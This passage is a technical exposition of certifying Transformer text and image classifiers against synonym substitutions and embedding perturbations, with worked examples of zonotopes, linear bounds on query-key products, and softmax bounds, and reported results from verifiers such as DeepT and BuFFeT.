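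### A synonym set in two dimensions

Suppose an embedding has two entries, x₁ and x₂, and the word "good" has two permitted replacements:

good = (0.2, 0.5), great = (0.4, 0.9), fine = (0.1, 0.3).

The smallest box around the three points is [0.1, 0.4] × [0.3, 0.9]. It contains infinitely many points, and only three of them are words on the list. It may also contain words that are not on the list. Suppose "bad" has the embedding (0.3, 0.5), which is inside the box, and the classifier's margin for the label "positive" is

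margin = x₂ − 2x₁.

The margin is 0.1 for all three permitted words and −0.1 for "bad", so the classifier classifies all four words correctly. But the smallest margin in the box is 0.3 − 2 · 0.4 = −0.5, so a verifier that starts from the box cannot certify the word. A tighter method for the rest of the network would not help, because the box contains points with the wrong label.

A zonotope can do better here because the three words lie on a line. One noise symbol is enough:

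x₁ = 0.25 + 0.15ε, x₂ = 0.6 + 0.3ε.

Setting ε to −1, −1/3 and 1 gives "fine", "good" and "great". The terms 0.3ε and 2 · 0.15ε cancel in the margin, leaving exactly 0.1. An ℓ2 ball around "good" does worse than the box because it must have a radius of √0.2 ≈ 0.447 to reach "great", which gives it more than three times the area of the box.

| Set given to the verifier | Area | Contains "bad" | Smallest margin |
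|---|---|---|---|
| The three words | 0 | No | 0.1 |
| Zonotope with one noise symbol | 0 | No | 0.1 |
| Box | 0.18 | Yes | −0.5 |
| ℓ2 ball around "good" | 0.63 | Yes | −0.9 |

Real synonyms rarely lie on a line. Five vectors x₀, …, x₄ with 256 entries each do, however, always fit in a flat region of at most four dimensions, so four noise symbols are enough to enclose them:

x₀ + λ₁(x₁ − x₀) + … + λ₄(x₄ − x₀), with λᵢ = ½ + ½εᵢ.

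Each λᵢ ranges from 0 to 1. Setting them all to 0 gives the original word, and setting only one to 1 gives a replacement. The zonotope needs four symbols for these five words, while a box may need 256. However, the zonotope also contains unneeded points such as x₁ + x₂ − x₀, which results from setting λ₁ and λ₂ to 1 and the rest to 0. Such a point can lie outside the box, so neither enclosure is always better.

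Requiring the λᵢ to sum to at most 1 removes those points and reduces the region to a simplex, the set of all weighted averages of the five words. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* models synonym replacements and character flips this way before it applies interval bounds. An affine function reaches its extreme values over a simplex at the corners, which are the five words. If the first operation is affine, as it is for queries, keys and values, the verifier can get the exact range of each output by computing it for each word.

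### Certification against enumeration

A synonym set is finite, so the simplest verifier runs the classifier on every permitted sentence. This is sound and complete, but the number of sentences grows exponentially. With 20 words and five options for each, counting the original word, there are

5²⁰ ≈ 9.5 × 10¹³

sentences. A computer that classified 10,000 of them per second would need about 300 years.

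Linear bounds avoid this growth because they treat the positions separately. Suppose the verifier has shown that the margin is at least w₁·x₁ + … + w₂₀·x₂₀ plus a constant, where xᵢ is now the whole vector at position i. This expression can be minimized by minimizing each of the 20 terms separately, which takes 5 dot products per position. These 100 dot products cover all 9.5 × 10¹³ sentences without making the linear bound any looser.

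Bonaert and colleagues tested their multi-norm zonotope verifier, DeepT, on this kind of attack, letting the adversary replace every word in a long sequence with any of its synonyms at once. They report a high certification rate on sequences for which enumeration would take about 100 to 1,000 times as long as certification. Those sequences must have had far fewer combinations than the 20-word example. For enumerating that example's 9.5 × 10¹³ sentences to take only 1,000 times as long as certification, one certificate would have to take as long as 95 billion runs of the classifier.

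Bonaert and colleagues describe this as the first certification of Transformers against synonym attacks on long sequences. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) had already certified BERT, a large and widely used pre-trained encoder, with a different technique called randomised smoothing. This method classifies many versions of a sentence with randomly substituted words and derives a guarantee from the statistics of the predictions. It needs only the model's outputs, so it works regardless of the network's size and structure. But the guarantee applies to the ensemble that combines the predictions for those random versions, whereas DeepT proves a property of the original network.

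### Why positional encoding needs no approximation

The positional encoding of the original Transformer adds a fixed vector pᵢ to the embedding at position i. For a zonotope this gives

(c + Gε) + pᵢ = (c + pᵢ) + Gε.

Adding the positional encoding pᵢ shifts the centre and leaves the coefficients unchanged. Interval bounds lose no precision either. With pᵢ = (0.5, −0.2), the box [0.1, 0.4] × [0.3, 0.9] becomes [0.6, 0.9] × [0.1, 0.7], which has the same width and height. This holds whether the positional vectors come from a formula or from training, because they are fixed when the verifier runs.

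Many newer models use rotary encodings, which act on the queries and keys. The model splits each of these vectors into pairs of entries and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the position. For the row vector xᵢ at position i, the rotated query is

(xᵢW_Q)Rᵢ = xᵢ(W_QRᵢ),

where Rᵢ is a fixed rotation matrix. A verifier can multiply W_Q and Rᵢ in advance and treat the result as an ordinary weight matrix that differs between positions. The key at position j gets the matrix W_KRⱼ in the same way. Both steps are exact for zonotopes and backward linear bounds. Interval arithmetic can lose precision, since a square with sides [−1, 1] turned by 45 degrees no longer lines up with the axes. The smallest box around it has sides [−1.41, 1.41].

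Relative-position biases add a learned number to each attention score:

Sᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ/√d_k + b(i − j).

A relative bias adds to each attention score a number that depends only on the distance between the two positions. The verifier can therefore treat it as a constant, which shifts the range of the score without widening it. With both rotary encodings and relative biases, the verifier still has to approximate the product of query and key, but the positions add no further approximation.

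### Insertions, deletions and reordering

All three arguments assume that every word keeps its position. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni (2024), in *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN*, illustrate the problem with the input "to the", whose word embeddings are t₁ and t₂. If the adversary deletes "to", "the" moves to the first position and its vector becomes t₂ + p₁. A verifier that kept the old vector, t₂ + p₂, would analyse an input that the network never receives.

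In a longer sentence, deleting the first word changes the vector at every later position. Rotary encodings and relative biases limit the change in the first attention layer, because two words that both follow the deleted word stay the same distance apart and keep the same attention score. Deleting a word between two others does change their score. With any encoding, a deletion also changes the number of rows in the embedding matrix, and a single zonotope can only describe matrices of one fixed shape.

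Replacing a word with a synonym can also change the input's length when tokens are pieces of words. If the tokenizer keeps "film" as one token but splits its replacement into two, the substitution adds a token. A verifier for fixed-length inputs has to exclude such replacements or handle each length separately.

Certifying each edited sentence separately is practical if the adversary can make only a few edits. A 20-word sentence has 211 versions with at most two deletions, counting the original, so the verifier can enclose the synonyms in each version and compute 211 certificates. If the 20 words are all different, swapping two of them gives only 190 new sentences, but allowing any order gives about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ sentences, which is too many to certify separately.

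Zhang and colleagues deal with changes of length inside the verifier. Their method, ARC-Tran, stores word embeddings and positional encodings separately and writes

eᵢⱼ = tⱼ + pᵢ

for original word j when it lands at position i. It then tracks intervals for the states that the network can reach after each permitted combination of edits. They tested it on film-review sentences from the SST2 dataset and allowed up to two duplicated words and two synonym substitutions. This set is small enough to enumerate, so they could compare the certificates with the true answer.

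| Training | Accuracy on unchanged text | Robust by enumeration | Certified by ARC-Tran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 79.90% | 63.32% | 9.06% |
| With ARC-Tran | 79.19% | 72.71% | 64.80% |

For the normally trained model, the verifier failed to certify most of the robust sentences. Training against the verifier's bounds cut the gap from 54 percentage points to 8 and lowered ordinary accuracy by less than one point. However, the classifier had a single Transformer layer without layer normalisation, so the experiment does not show how well the approach works on deeper models.

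Randomised smoothing can cover length changes without modelling them inside the network. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) certify robustness to insertions, deletions and substitutions together by classifying copies of the text with random parts deleted. *Text-CRS* (2023) represents a text with an embedding matrix for the words and a permutation matrix for their order. A synonym substitution changes only the embedding matrix, while reordering changes the permutation matrix.

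### Image patches

A vision Transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. It lists the pixel values of a patch in a vector u and computes

x = uE + b + p,

where E is a learned matrix, b a learned bias and p the positional encoding of the patch. There is no table lookup. The whole step is affine, so zonotopes and backward linear bounds carry a pixel perturbation through it exactly. The same is true if the model computes its embeddings with a convolution, which is also an affine map.

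Intervals lose information even at the embedding. If an embedding computes the sum and difference of two pixels, like a + b and a − b in the first section, the box around the two outputs has twice the area of the set they can reach.

The perturbation set also has a clearer meaning for images than for text. If each pixel may change by at most one brightness level out of 255, any combination of whole-level changes within the valid range gives an image that someone could feed to the classifier. The set also contains points between brightness levels, but they are very close to real images.

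With images, however, the adversary usually controls every pixel. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 pixel values and becomes 196 tokens when split into 16 × 16 patches. An ℓ∞ perturbation of the whole image needs one noise symbol per pixel value, whereas one perturbed word in the models of Shi and colleagues needs 256. Every token is uncertain from the start, so every product of a query and a key in the first attention layer has two uncertain factors.

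### What an embedding-space radius says about words

A certified radius is much harder to interpret for text. As *The King is Naked* (2021) points out, most embeddings give every word its own vector but leave other vectors without a word. A ball around "good" therefore consists almost entirely of points that no text can produce. The certificate covers a replacement word only if its vector lies inside the ball. In the two-dimensional example, a certified radius of 0.3 would cover "fine", at a distance of 0.22, but not "great", at 0.45.

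For each position in ten test sentences, Shi and colleagues searched the vocabulary for the nearest replacement word that changed the label. In their one-layer model for SST, that word was 0.658 away on average in the ℓ2 norm, and the average certified radius was 0.454. For a three-layer model trained on Yelp reviews, the figures were 1.090 and 0.072. Loose bounds may explain only part of the gap between distance and radius. A point in the embedding space that matches no word may change the label at a shorter distance than any real word does, and even a perfect verifier could not certify a radius beyond that distance.

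Exhaustive search also weakens the case for using a ball to certify single-word changes. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, running the classifier 30,000 times determines exactly whether any replacement at a given position changes the prediction. Searching two positions together would take 900 million runs, so a certificate becomes useful when several words can change. In that case, a synonym set also has an advantage over a ball because it excludes most of the irrelevant points.

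Distance is also a poor measure of meaning. In the example, "bad" is only 0.1 away from "good", closer than either synonym. A classifier that distinguishes the two words cannot have a certified radius above 0.1, so a larger radius would be evidence of a worse classifier. Verification researchers use the term "embedding gap" for this mismatch between geometric regions and the meaning of sentences. *The King is Naked* proposes replacing robustness in a small ball with "semantic robustness", which tests how a model handles linguistic phenomena.

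Certified radii are not directly comparable between models. Multiplying every entry of an embedding table by 10 and having the network divide by 10 immediately afterwards leaves the label of every text unchanged but makes the certified radius 10 times as large. Some models also normalise the embeddings before the first layer, which changes the distances between them, so the radius depends on whether the ball is placed before or after this step.

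A radius can still carry information about a fixed model. Shi and colleagues divided each word's certified radius by the length of its embedding and treated the word with the smallest result as the most important in the sentence. They tested this on 100 SST sentences, scoring each chosen word by how far human raters had placed it from neutral, up to a maximum of 2. The words with the smallest radii averaged 0.57, compared with 0.47 for those with the largest gradients. The words with the largest radii averaged 0.01, compared with 0.40 for those with the smallest gradients. The radii identified emotionally neutral words much more reliably than the gradients did, even though almost none of the points in the certified balls were words.

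## Attention scores: multiplying two uncertain quantities

The main models of Shi and colleagues compute an attention score by summing 64 products qk and dividing by 8. Only the products need approximation. If the adversary can influence both factors, a verifier based on linear bounds has to enclose each product between two planes.

### Planes above and below a product

Let x lie in [l_x, u_x] and y in [l_y, u_y], and write w_x and w_y for the widths of these ranges. Both x − l_x and y − l_y are at least zero, so their product is too:

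(x − l_x)(y − l_y) ≥ 0.

Multiplying out and moving everything except xy to the right gives a lower plane:

xy ≥ l_y x + l_x y − l_x l_y. (L₁)

The differences u_x − x and u_y − y are also at least zero. Their product gives a second lower plane, and the two mixed products give two upper planes:

xy ≥ u_y x + u_x y − u_x u_y, (L₂)

xy ≤ u_y x + l_x y − l_x u_y, (U₁)

xy ≤ l_y x + u_x y − u_x l_y. (U₂)

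Optimisation researchers have used these four inequalities, known as the McCormick envelope, since the 1970s. Shi and colleagues use L₁ and U₁ in their verifier.

The derivation also gives the error. The difference between xy and L₁ is exactly

(x − l_x)(y − l_y),

which is the area of the rectangle between the point (x, y) and the corner (l_x, l_y). It is zero along the two edges that meet at that corner and reaches w_x w_y at the opposite corner. Its average over the box is w_x w_y/4. If one factor is fixed, its width is zero and the error disappears, so the same rule also covers products with only one uncertain factor.

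Shi and colleagues prove that no other plane below xy has a smaller average error, which also follows from a short argument. The average of a plane over a rectangle equals its value at the centre, so the best lower plane is the one that is highest there. The centre is halfway between the corners (l_x, u_y) and (u_x, l_y). A valid lower plane can't exceed l_x u_y at the first corner or u_x l_y at the second, so at the centre it can't exceed their average. L₁ and L₂ both equal xy at these corners, so both reach that limit and are equally good by this measure. Shi and colleagues use L₁.

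### A product on a box

Let q lie in [1, 3] and k in [−1, 2]. The widths are 2 and 3, and the formulas give

L₁ = −q + k + 1 and L₂ = 2q + 3k − 6.

| q | k | True product | −q + k + 1 | 2q + 3k − 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −7 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −1 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

At the centre of the box, both planes are too low by 1.5, which is also their average error, w_x w_y/4. At (3, 2), the plane −q + k + 1 is too low by 6, the largest possible error, while 2q + 3k − 6 is exact. At (1, −1), the first plane is exact and the second is too low by 6.

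As with the lower lines for a ReLU, the better plane depends on how the later layers use the result. Suppose they compute the margin qk − 2q − 3k + 7, whose minimum over the box is 1. The plane 2q + 3k − 6 gives a lower bound of exactly 1, but the plane −q + k + 1 gives only −5, so the certificate fails. For the margin qk + q − k, which also has a minimum of 1, the plane −q + k + 1 gives 1 and the plane 2q + 3k − 6 gives −5.

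### From products to a score

The planes are linear in q and k, but the verifier needs bounds that are linear in the perturbed word embeddings. Shi and colleagues bound every entry of every query and key with a lower and an upper linear function of those embeddings. They substitute these functions into the planes, using the sign of each coefficient to choose between lower and upper. In the lower plane −q + k + 1, for example, q has a negative coefficient and k a positive one, so the verifier substitutes the upper function for q and the lower function for k. Adding the 64 results and dividing by 8 gives a linear lower bound on the whole score.

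If every query and key entry has a range of width w, the average error of that bound is

64 · (w²/4) / 8 = 2w².

If loose bounds in one layer make the ranges of the queries and keys in the next layer 10% wider, the error in the next layer's attention scores grows by 21%, because the error scales with the square of the ranges' width.

Carrying bounds forward through attention and backward elsewhere loses almost no precision in small models. In tests by Shi and colleagues on classifiers with a quarter of the usual hidden size, this mixed method took 24 to 26 seconds, while the fully backward method took 140 to 181 seconds. The two methods' average certified radii differed by at most about 0.2%.

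### Blending the two lower planes

A verifier could use both lower planes and take the higher one at each point. In the example, this would reduce the average error from 1.5 to 0.5 and the largest error from 6 to 1.5. However, the bound for each product would then have two linear pieces, so a score with 64 products would require tracking up to 2⁶⁴ combinations, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹.

Liu and colleagues address this in their verifier, BuFFeT, by writing the higher plane with a ReLU:

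max(L₁, L₂) = L₁ + ReLU(L₂ − L₁).

If L₂ is higher, the ReLU adds the difference, and otherwise it adds nothing. The ReLU here is part of the proof, not of the network, but the same relaxation applies. Replacing ReLU(t) with its linear lower bound αt, for any α between 0 and 1, gives

L₁ + α(L₂ − L₁) = (1 − α)L₁ + αL₂.

This is again a single plane, equal to L₁ at α = 0 and L₂ at α = 1. In the example, α = ½ gives 0.5q + 2k − 2.5, whose largest error is 3 instead of 6. The upper planes can be combined the same way, since min(U₁, U₂) = U₁ − ReLU(U₁ − U₂).

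The ReLU is not strictly necessary, because a weighted average of two valid lower bounds is always a valid lower bound. Huang and colleagues get the same family of planes directly by interpolation. They also observe that every plane in the family has the same average error, so average error can't be used to choose α. The ReLU does connect the problem to existing methods for choosing slopes in ordinary networks, and BuFFeT uses two of them.

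### Choosing the blend by a rule

The rule-based version, r-BuFFeT, always picks one of the two original planes. It computes the range [l, u] of the ReLU's input, L₂ − L₁, and applies the smallest-area rule for a ReLU's lower line. It picks L₂ if the range extends further above zero than below it, and L₁ if it extends further below.

For a product, however, the rule often gives a tie. In the example, L₂ − L₁ is 3q + 2k − 7, which ranges over [−6, 6]. This symmetry is general, since the difference runs from −w_x w_y to w_x w_y over any box. Liu and colleagues express l and u through separate bounds on q and k. If these are the same bounds that define the planes, the formula always gives a tie. The differences they measured between r-BuFFeT and the original method presumably come from ranges computed with other information, such as the linear functions of the embeddings, or from the way the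 code breaks ties.

In the first layer, the tie remains even when the linear functions are taken into account. The queries and keys there are exact affine functions of the embeddings, and L₂ − L₁ is zero at the original input. Since the ball around that input is symmetric, the range of L₂ − L₁ is symmetric about zero.

### Choosing the blend by optimisation

The optimised version, o-BuFFeT, gives each ReLU its own α and tunes all of them together by gradient steps, as α,β-CROWN does with the slopes in ordinary networks. It uses Adam, a standard algorithm for training neural networks, with the loss

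log(1 + exp(−margin bound)),

which falls as the bound rises. The search can stop once the bound is positive.

Each query–key product needs one α for its lower plane and another for its upper plane. A layer with 20 tokens and 512 hidden entries has 20² · 512 = 204,800 such products and up to 409,600 values of α. When the adversary changes only one word, many first-layer products have a fixed factor, so their α values have no effect.

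In three runs on Yelp reviews, Liu and colleagues recorded how the margin bound changed during the search. In one run, the search started from random slopes and proved robustness after about 100 steps, but its bound took about 600 steps to overtake the one from the original planes. In another, the original planes gave a negative bound, and the optimised bound became positive after about 800 steps. Liu and colleagues suggest starting from the original planes in future, which would save the hundreds of steps needed to catch up.

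### What BuFFeT gains and costs

Liu and colleagues tested both versions on ten models, five trained on SST film reviews and five on Yelp reviews. Each set of five consisted of standard Transformers with one, two, three and six layers, plus TinyBERT, a compact version of BERT with four layers and 12 heads. The standard models had eight heads, 512 hidden entries and normalisation without the division. Each model had 140 verification tasks, 1,400 in all. In each task, the adversary could move one word's embedding within an ℓ1 ball, and the verifier searched for the largest radius it could certify. The baseline was the mixed method of Shi and colleagues.

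With one layer, both versions did about as well as the baseline on SST and slightly better on Yelp. The advantage grew with depth. On the six-layer models, the certified radius reached up to 1.8 times the baseline with r-BuFFeT and up to 3.6 times with o-BuFFeT. On TinyBERT, it reached up to about 2.7 times the baseline. These maximums come from the most favourable tasks, so the typical gain is smaller.

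Neither version beat the baseline in every case. r-BuFFeT certified smaller radii in a few cases, including some for the six-layer Yelp model and for TinyBERT on both datasets. o-BuFFeT did worse only with the three-layer Yelp model. Its search includes the planes of Shi and colleagues, so a perfect search would never do worse than the baseline, but gradient descent can miss the best values.

The table gives the average time per task in seconds.

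| Model | SST, baseline | SST, r-BuFFeT | SST, o-BuFFeT | Yelp, baseline | Yelp, r-BuFFeT | Yelp, o-BuFFeT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 | 0.09 | 5.77 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 2.68 |
| 2 layers | 0.17 | 0.26 | 14.70 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 12.97 |
| 3 layers | 1.05 | 1.76 | 101.72 | 0.92 | 1.26 | 77.61 |
| 6 layers | 11.38 | 12.57 | 973.50 | 8.05 | 9.43 | 673.42 |
| TinyBERT | 4.30 | 5.27 | 281.07 | 2.29 | 3.34 | 175.38 |

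The rule adds at most about 70% to the running time. Optimisation multiplies it by 33 to 97, because each step takes roughly as much work as one baseline pass. This factor does not grow with depth, but the baseline is slower on deeper models, so a six-layer SST task takes about 16 minutes.

In a smaller experiment at a fixed radius on the three-layer SST model, o-BuFFeT raised the lower bound on the margin by an average of 0.463% over the baseline. A tighter softmax bound raised it by 1.182%, and both together raised it by 1.610%. The combined gain is close to the sum of the two, which suggests that the methods remove different errors. The results also suggest that the products were not the main source of looseness in this model that a better relaxation could remove.

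### A second test of the same planes

Huang and colleagues tested interpolated planes independently, tracing the bounds backward through the whole network. They used 20 test sentences per dataset and models with one to three layers, perturbing one word at a time. The table shows the average certified radius in the ℓ2 norm.

| Model | Original planes | Interpolated planes | Tangent planes |
|---|---|---|---|
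| Yelp, 1 layer | 0.3065 | 0.3232 | 0.3179 |
| Yelp, 2 layers | 0.2109 | 0.2213 | 0.2108 |
| Yelp, 3 layers | 0.1300 | 0.1415 | 0.1356 |
| SST, 1 layer | 0.4657 | 0.4680 | 0.4306 |
| SST, 2 layers | 0.3291 | 0.3362 | 0.3351 |
| SST, 3 layers | 0.2706 | 0.2786 | 0.2728 |

Across all three norms, interpolation increased the average radius by 0.3% to 10%. These averages are a better guide than BuFFeT's best cases to how much tuning the planes helps in shallow models. Interpolation also added less computing time than BuFFeT did. Checking one radius on a three-layer model took up to 100 seconds with interpolation, compared with up to 21 seconds with the original planes.

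The last column comes from a different construction. Huang and colleagues first derive a curved lower bound that bends upwards. In the example it is

qk + 0.75(q − 2)² + ⅓(k − 0.5)² − 1.5.

This surface is exact at all four corners of the box and has an average error of 1, compared with 1.5 for the best plane. Any plane tangent to it is a valid lower bound, and the verifier optimises the point of contact.

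But the advantage disappears once the verifier replaces the surface with a tangent plane. The tangent at (3, 0.5), for instance, is 2q + 3k − 6.75, which is parallel to L₂ and lies 0.75 below it. For every tangent plane, some interpolated plane is at least as high everywhere in the box. Tangent planes therefore can't improve on interpolation for a single product, and their average radius was lower in every setting that Huang and colleagues tested. They gave a larger radius on some individual sentences, probably because the optimiser got stuck at different points.

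### Dot products of zonotopes

The zonotope method takes the whole dot product in one step. Let the query be a + Gε and the key b + Hε, where a and b are the centres, G and H are matrices of coefficients, and both vectors share the noise symbols ε. Multiplying out gives

q·k = a·b + (Gᵀb + Hᵀa)·ε + (Gε)·(Hε).

The first two terms form a zonotope on the existing symbols and need no approximation. The third term is the quadratic remainder, a sum of products of noise symbols. The verifier computes an interval [l, u] that contains it and writes

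remainder = (l + u)/2 + ((u − l)/2) · ε_new.

Each score therefore gets one new symbol, however many entries the query and key have. The section on residual connections covers how the growing number of symbols affects later layers.

The abstract transformer in Bonaert and colleagues' DeepT extends this to multi-norm zonotopes, where some symbols share an ℓ1 or ℓ2 constraint. The expansion is the same, but the remainder also contains products of two input symbols and products of an input symbol with an error symbol. DeepT has two ways to bound the remainder, one fast and one more precise.

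The fast approach avoids multiplying out the symbols. In its simplest form, it reads off the largest possible size of each entry of Gε and Hε from the coefficients. If these sizes are g₁, g₂, … for the query and h₁, h₂, … for the key, then

|(Gε)·(Hε)| ≤ g₁h₁ + g₂h₂ + … .

The verifier can compute the sizes once for each query and key and reuse them for every score, so each score needs only 64 multiplications. But the bound treats the uncertain parts of the query and the key as if they varied independently.

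The more precise approach multiplies the matrices first. With M = GᵀH, the remainder is the sum of M_ij ε_i ε_j over all pairs i and j. The verifier can then use the range [0, 1] for each square ε_i² instead of [−1, 1], which halves the width. It can also add the coefficients of ε_i ε_j and ε_j ε_i before taking absolute values, since the two products are equal, and the coefficients may cancel. However, the verifier must compute one entry of M for every pair of symbols. With 1,000 symbols and 64-entry vectors, this takes 64 million multiplications for each score.

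### What each method remembers

Three small cases show how these methods handle dependence between the query and the key. In the first two, q and k have one entry each, with the same ranges as before. In the third, they have two entries each.

- **Independent:** q = 2 + ε₁ and k = 0.5 + 1.5ε₂.
- **Shared symbol:** q = 2 + ε₁ and k = 0.5 + 1.5ε₁.
- **Cancelling:** q = (2 + ε₁, 1 + ε₂) and k = (3 + ε₂, 1 − ε₁).

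In the cancelling case, the first product contains ε₁ε₂ and the second contains −ε₁ε₂, so the dot product is exactly 7 + 2ε₁ + 3ε₂.

| Method | Independent | Shared symbol | Cancelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| True range | [−3, 6] | [−1, 6] | [2, 12] |
| Intervals | [−3, 6] | [−3, 6] | [2, 16] |
| Planes L₁ and U₁ | [−3, 6] | [−1, 6] | [2, 16] |
| Best blend of planes | [−3, 6] | [−1, 6] | [2, 12] |
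| Zonotope, fast | [−4, 6] | [−4, 6] | [0, 14] |
| Zonotope, precise | [−4, 6] | [−2.5, 6] | [2, 12] |

The planes of Shi and colleagues recover some of the dependence that intervals lose. The verifier chooses their coefficients from the separate ranges of q and k, as if every point in the box were possible. It then writes both factors in terms of the same input. In the shared-symbol case, the lower plane −q + k + 1 becomes −0.5 + 0.5ε₁, whose minimum of −1 is also the true minimum of qk.

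Blending also adds no direct information about dependence, because every plane in the family is valid over the whole box. But the optimiser selects planes using the final margin, which the verifier computes after substituting the shared input. This can lead to planes that are accurate at the combinations of q and k that affect the margin. In the cancelling case, switching both products from U₁ to U₂ lowers the upper bound from 16 to 12.

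The zonotope keeps all of the dependence in its affine part. In the remainder, the fast method drops the dependence, while the precise method keeps much of it. In the cancelling case, the precise zonotope is the exact function 7 + 2ε₁ + 3ε₂, so a later layer that subtracts the same quantity gets exactly zero. The blended planes give the right range but leave a gap between the lower and upper functions, which carries into later layers.

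Even so, the zonotope gives a wider range than the planes in the first two cases, because its lower and upper bounds have to be parallel. For independent factors, its lower bound is 0.5q + 2k − 2.5, which is the blend with α = ½. Huang and colleagues note that this plane is also the tangent to their curved bound at the centre of the box. It has the same average error as L₁ and L₂, but a zonotope verifier can't tilt it towards one corner when that would give a better bound on the margin.

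Published comparisons do not show which approach is better overall. Bonaert and colleagues report that DeepT certifies average radii 28 times as large as those of the previous state of the art. Huang and colleagues write that DeepT is much more efficient than the backward method of Shi and colleagues but does not achieve better verification results. Both can be true if the 28-fold gain is over the mixed method, whose forward pass through attention may lose far more precision in deep networks than in the small models on which Shi and colleagues tested it.

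The same planes and the same zonotope expansion also apply to the second matrix multiplication in attention, between the attention weights and the values.

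## Softmax: turning uncertain scores into weights

The verifier has now bounded each row of attention scores s₁, …, sₙ with lower and upper linear functions or a zonotope. It needs the same kind of bounds on the weights that softmax computes from these scores.

### Exponential, sum, reciprocal, product

Shi and colleagues follow the softmax formula one step at a time. They bound each exponential, add the bounds, bound the reciprocal of the sum, and multiply that reciprocal by each exponential.

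The graph of the exponential bends upwards. On a range [l, u], the chord between the endpoints therefore lies above the graph, and every tangent lies below it. For a score in [0, 1], the chord and the tangent at the midpoint give

exp(s) ≤ 1 + 1.719s and exp(s) ≥ 1.648(s + 0.5).

A zonotope needs two parallel bounding lines, so the chord is one and the tangent with the same slope is the other. The tangent touches the graph at about s = 0.54.

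The lower line has to satisfy one more condition. The tangent at a point d is

exp(d) · (s − d + 1),

and it falls below zero at s = l if d is greater than l + 1. The sum of such lines could then reach zero, and the reciprocal would have no finite upper bound. Shi and colleagues prevent this by choosing d as the midpoint of the range or l + 0.99, whichever is smaller. The cap has no effect on ranges narrower than 1.98.

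On wide ranges, the cap keeps the bound finite but makes it very loose. Suppose two scores each lie in [0, 4]. The capped tangent is 2.69(s + 0.01), which is 0.027 at s = 0, where the exponential is 1. If the verifier uses these lines to bound the denominator, it gets a minimum of 0.054 instead of 2. The upper bound on the reciprocal is then about 18.6, although the true maximum is 0.5.

Adding the exponentials introduces no further error. The reciprocal also bends upwards on positive numbers, so it gets a chord above and a tangent below. With y in [l, u] and midpoint m,

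2/m − y/m² ≤ 1/y ≤ 1/l + 1/u − y/(lu).

The lower line equals l/m² at y = u, so it stays positive without a cap. The verifier uses the planes from the previous section for the final product.

Each approximation widens the range the next one has to cover. With two scores in [0, 1], the denominator is at least 2, but the two tangents give a lower bound of only 1.65. The chord for the reciprocal then has to cover values the denominator never takes, which makes it looser over the whole range.

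### An impossible weight

The formula has another weakness, which shows up most clearly with intervals. Take two scores in [0, 1] again and compute the first weight as

exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)).

Each exponential lies in [1, 2.72], so the denominator lies in [2, 5.44]. Dividing the smallest numerator by the largest denominator gives 0.18, and dividing the largest numerator by the smallest denominator gives 1.36. But a softmax weight can never exceed 1. The value 1.36 would require s₁ to be 1 in the numerator and 0 in the denominator.

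Dividing the top and bottom by exp(s₁) removes the conflict:

1 / (1 + exp(s₂ − s₁)).

This is the difference form of softmax. Since s₂ − s₁ lies in [−1, 1], the weight lies in [0.27, 0.73]. It reaches 0.27 when s₁ = 0 and s₂ = 1, and 0.73 when s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 0, so both bounds are exact.

The same holds for any number of scores that vary independently. A weight increases with its own score and decreases with all the others, so it is smallest when its own score is at the lower end of its range and the others are at their upper ends. The difference form computes its lower bound from exactly this combination.

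The original formula's bounds remain too wide even when the scores are less uncertain. With both scores in [0, 0.1], the true range of the weight is [0.475, 0.525], but the original formula gives [0.452, 0.553], which is about twice as wide.

### Why DeepT uses the difference form

DeepT, the zonotope verifier of Bonaert and colleagues, computes softmax from the differences between scores. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, explain that this makes the approximations easier and avoids the final multiplication that Shi and colleagues need. Zonotopes handle products of uncertain quantities poorly, so avoiding one helps.

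Subtracting scores is also an affine step, so it is exact for zonotopes. All the scores in a row use the same query, so a change to that query can move many of them together. For example, if s₁ = 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ and s₂ = 0.5 + 0.5ε₁, both scores range over [0, 1], but their difference is always zero, so the difference form gives each a weight of exactly 0.5.

The constant 1 in the denominator also helps bound the weight. If the lower lines for the exponentials are never negative, the denominator is at least 1, so its reciprocal, the weight, is at most 1. For two scores in [0, 4], this bound of 1 on the weight replaces the upper bound of 18.6 on the reciprocal. The weight's true maximum is 0.98.

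The difference form requires more exponentials because it needs n − 1 new ones for each weight, while the original formula uses the same n for every weight in a row. For the 32-token layer with four heads counted earlier, the difference form raises the number of exponentials from 4,096 to 126,976 and the number of reciprocals from 128 to 4,096, but it eliminates 4,096 products.

### Making the weights sum to one

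A verifier approximates each softmax weight separately, so even if the range of every weight is exact, its approximation can include combinations of weights that don't sum to 1. Wei and colleagues note that DeepT explicitly constrains the weights to sum to 1, whereas the verifier of Shi and colleagues does not.

In a zonotope, this constraint is a linear equation between noise symbols. Suppose the approximations of two weights are

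w₁ = 0.5 − 0.2ε₁ + 0.1ε₂ and w₂ = 0.5 + 0.2ε₁ + 0.1ε₃,

where ε₂ and ε₃ stand for the approximation errors. Their sum is 1 + 0.1ε₂ + 0.1ε₃. It equals 1 only if ε₃ = −ε₂, so the verifier can replace ε₃ by −ε₂ in w₂.

The ranges of w₁ and w₂ stay the same, but the next step becomes much more precise. Suppose attention averages two fixed values, 10 and 11, with these weights. Before the replacement, the result is

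10w₁ + 11w₂ = 10.5 + 0.2ε₁ + ε₂ + 1.1ε₃,

which ranges over [8.2, 12.8], although an average of 10 and 11 can't lie outside [10, 11]. After the replacement it is 10.5 + 0.2ε₁ − 0.1ε₂, which ranges over [10.2, 10.8].

The equation can also narrow the range of a noise symbol. If the sum were 1.05 + 0.1ε₂ + 0.1ε₃, the two symbols would have to add up to −0.5 for it to equal 1. Neither could then exceed 0.5, so the verifier could shrink both ranges from [−1, 1] to [−1, 0.5].

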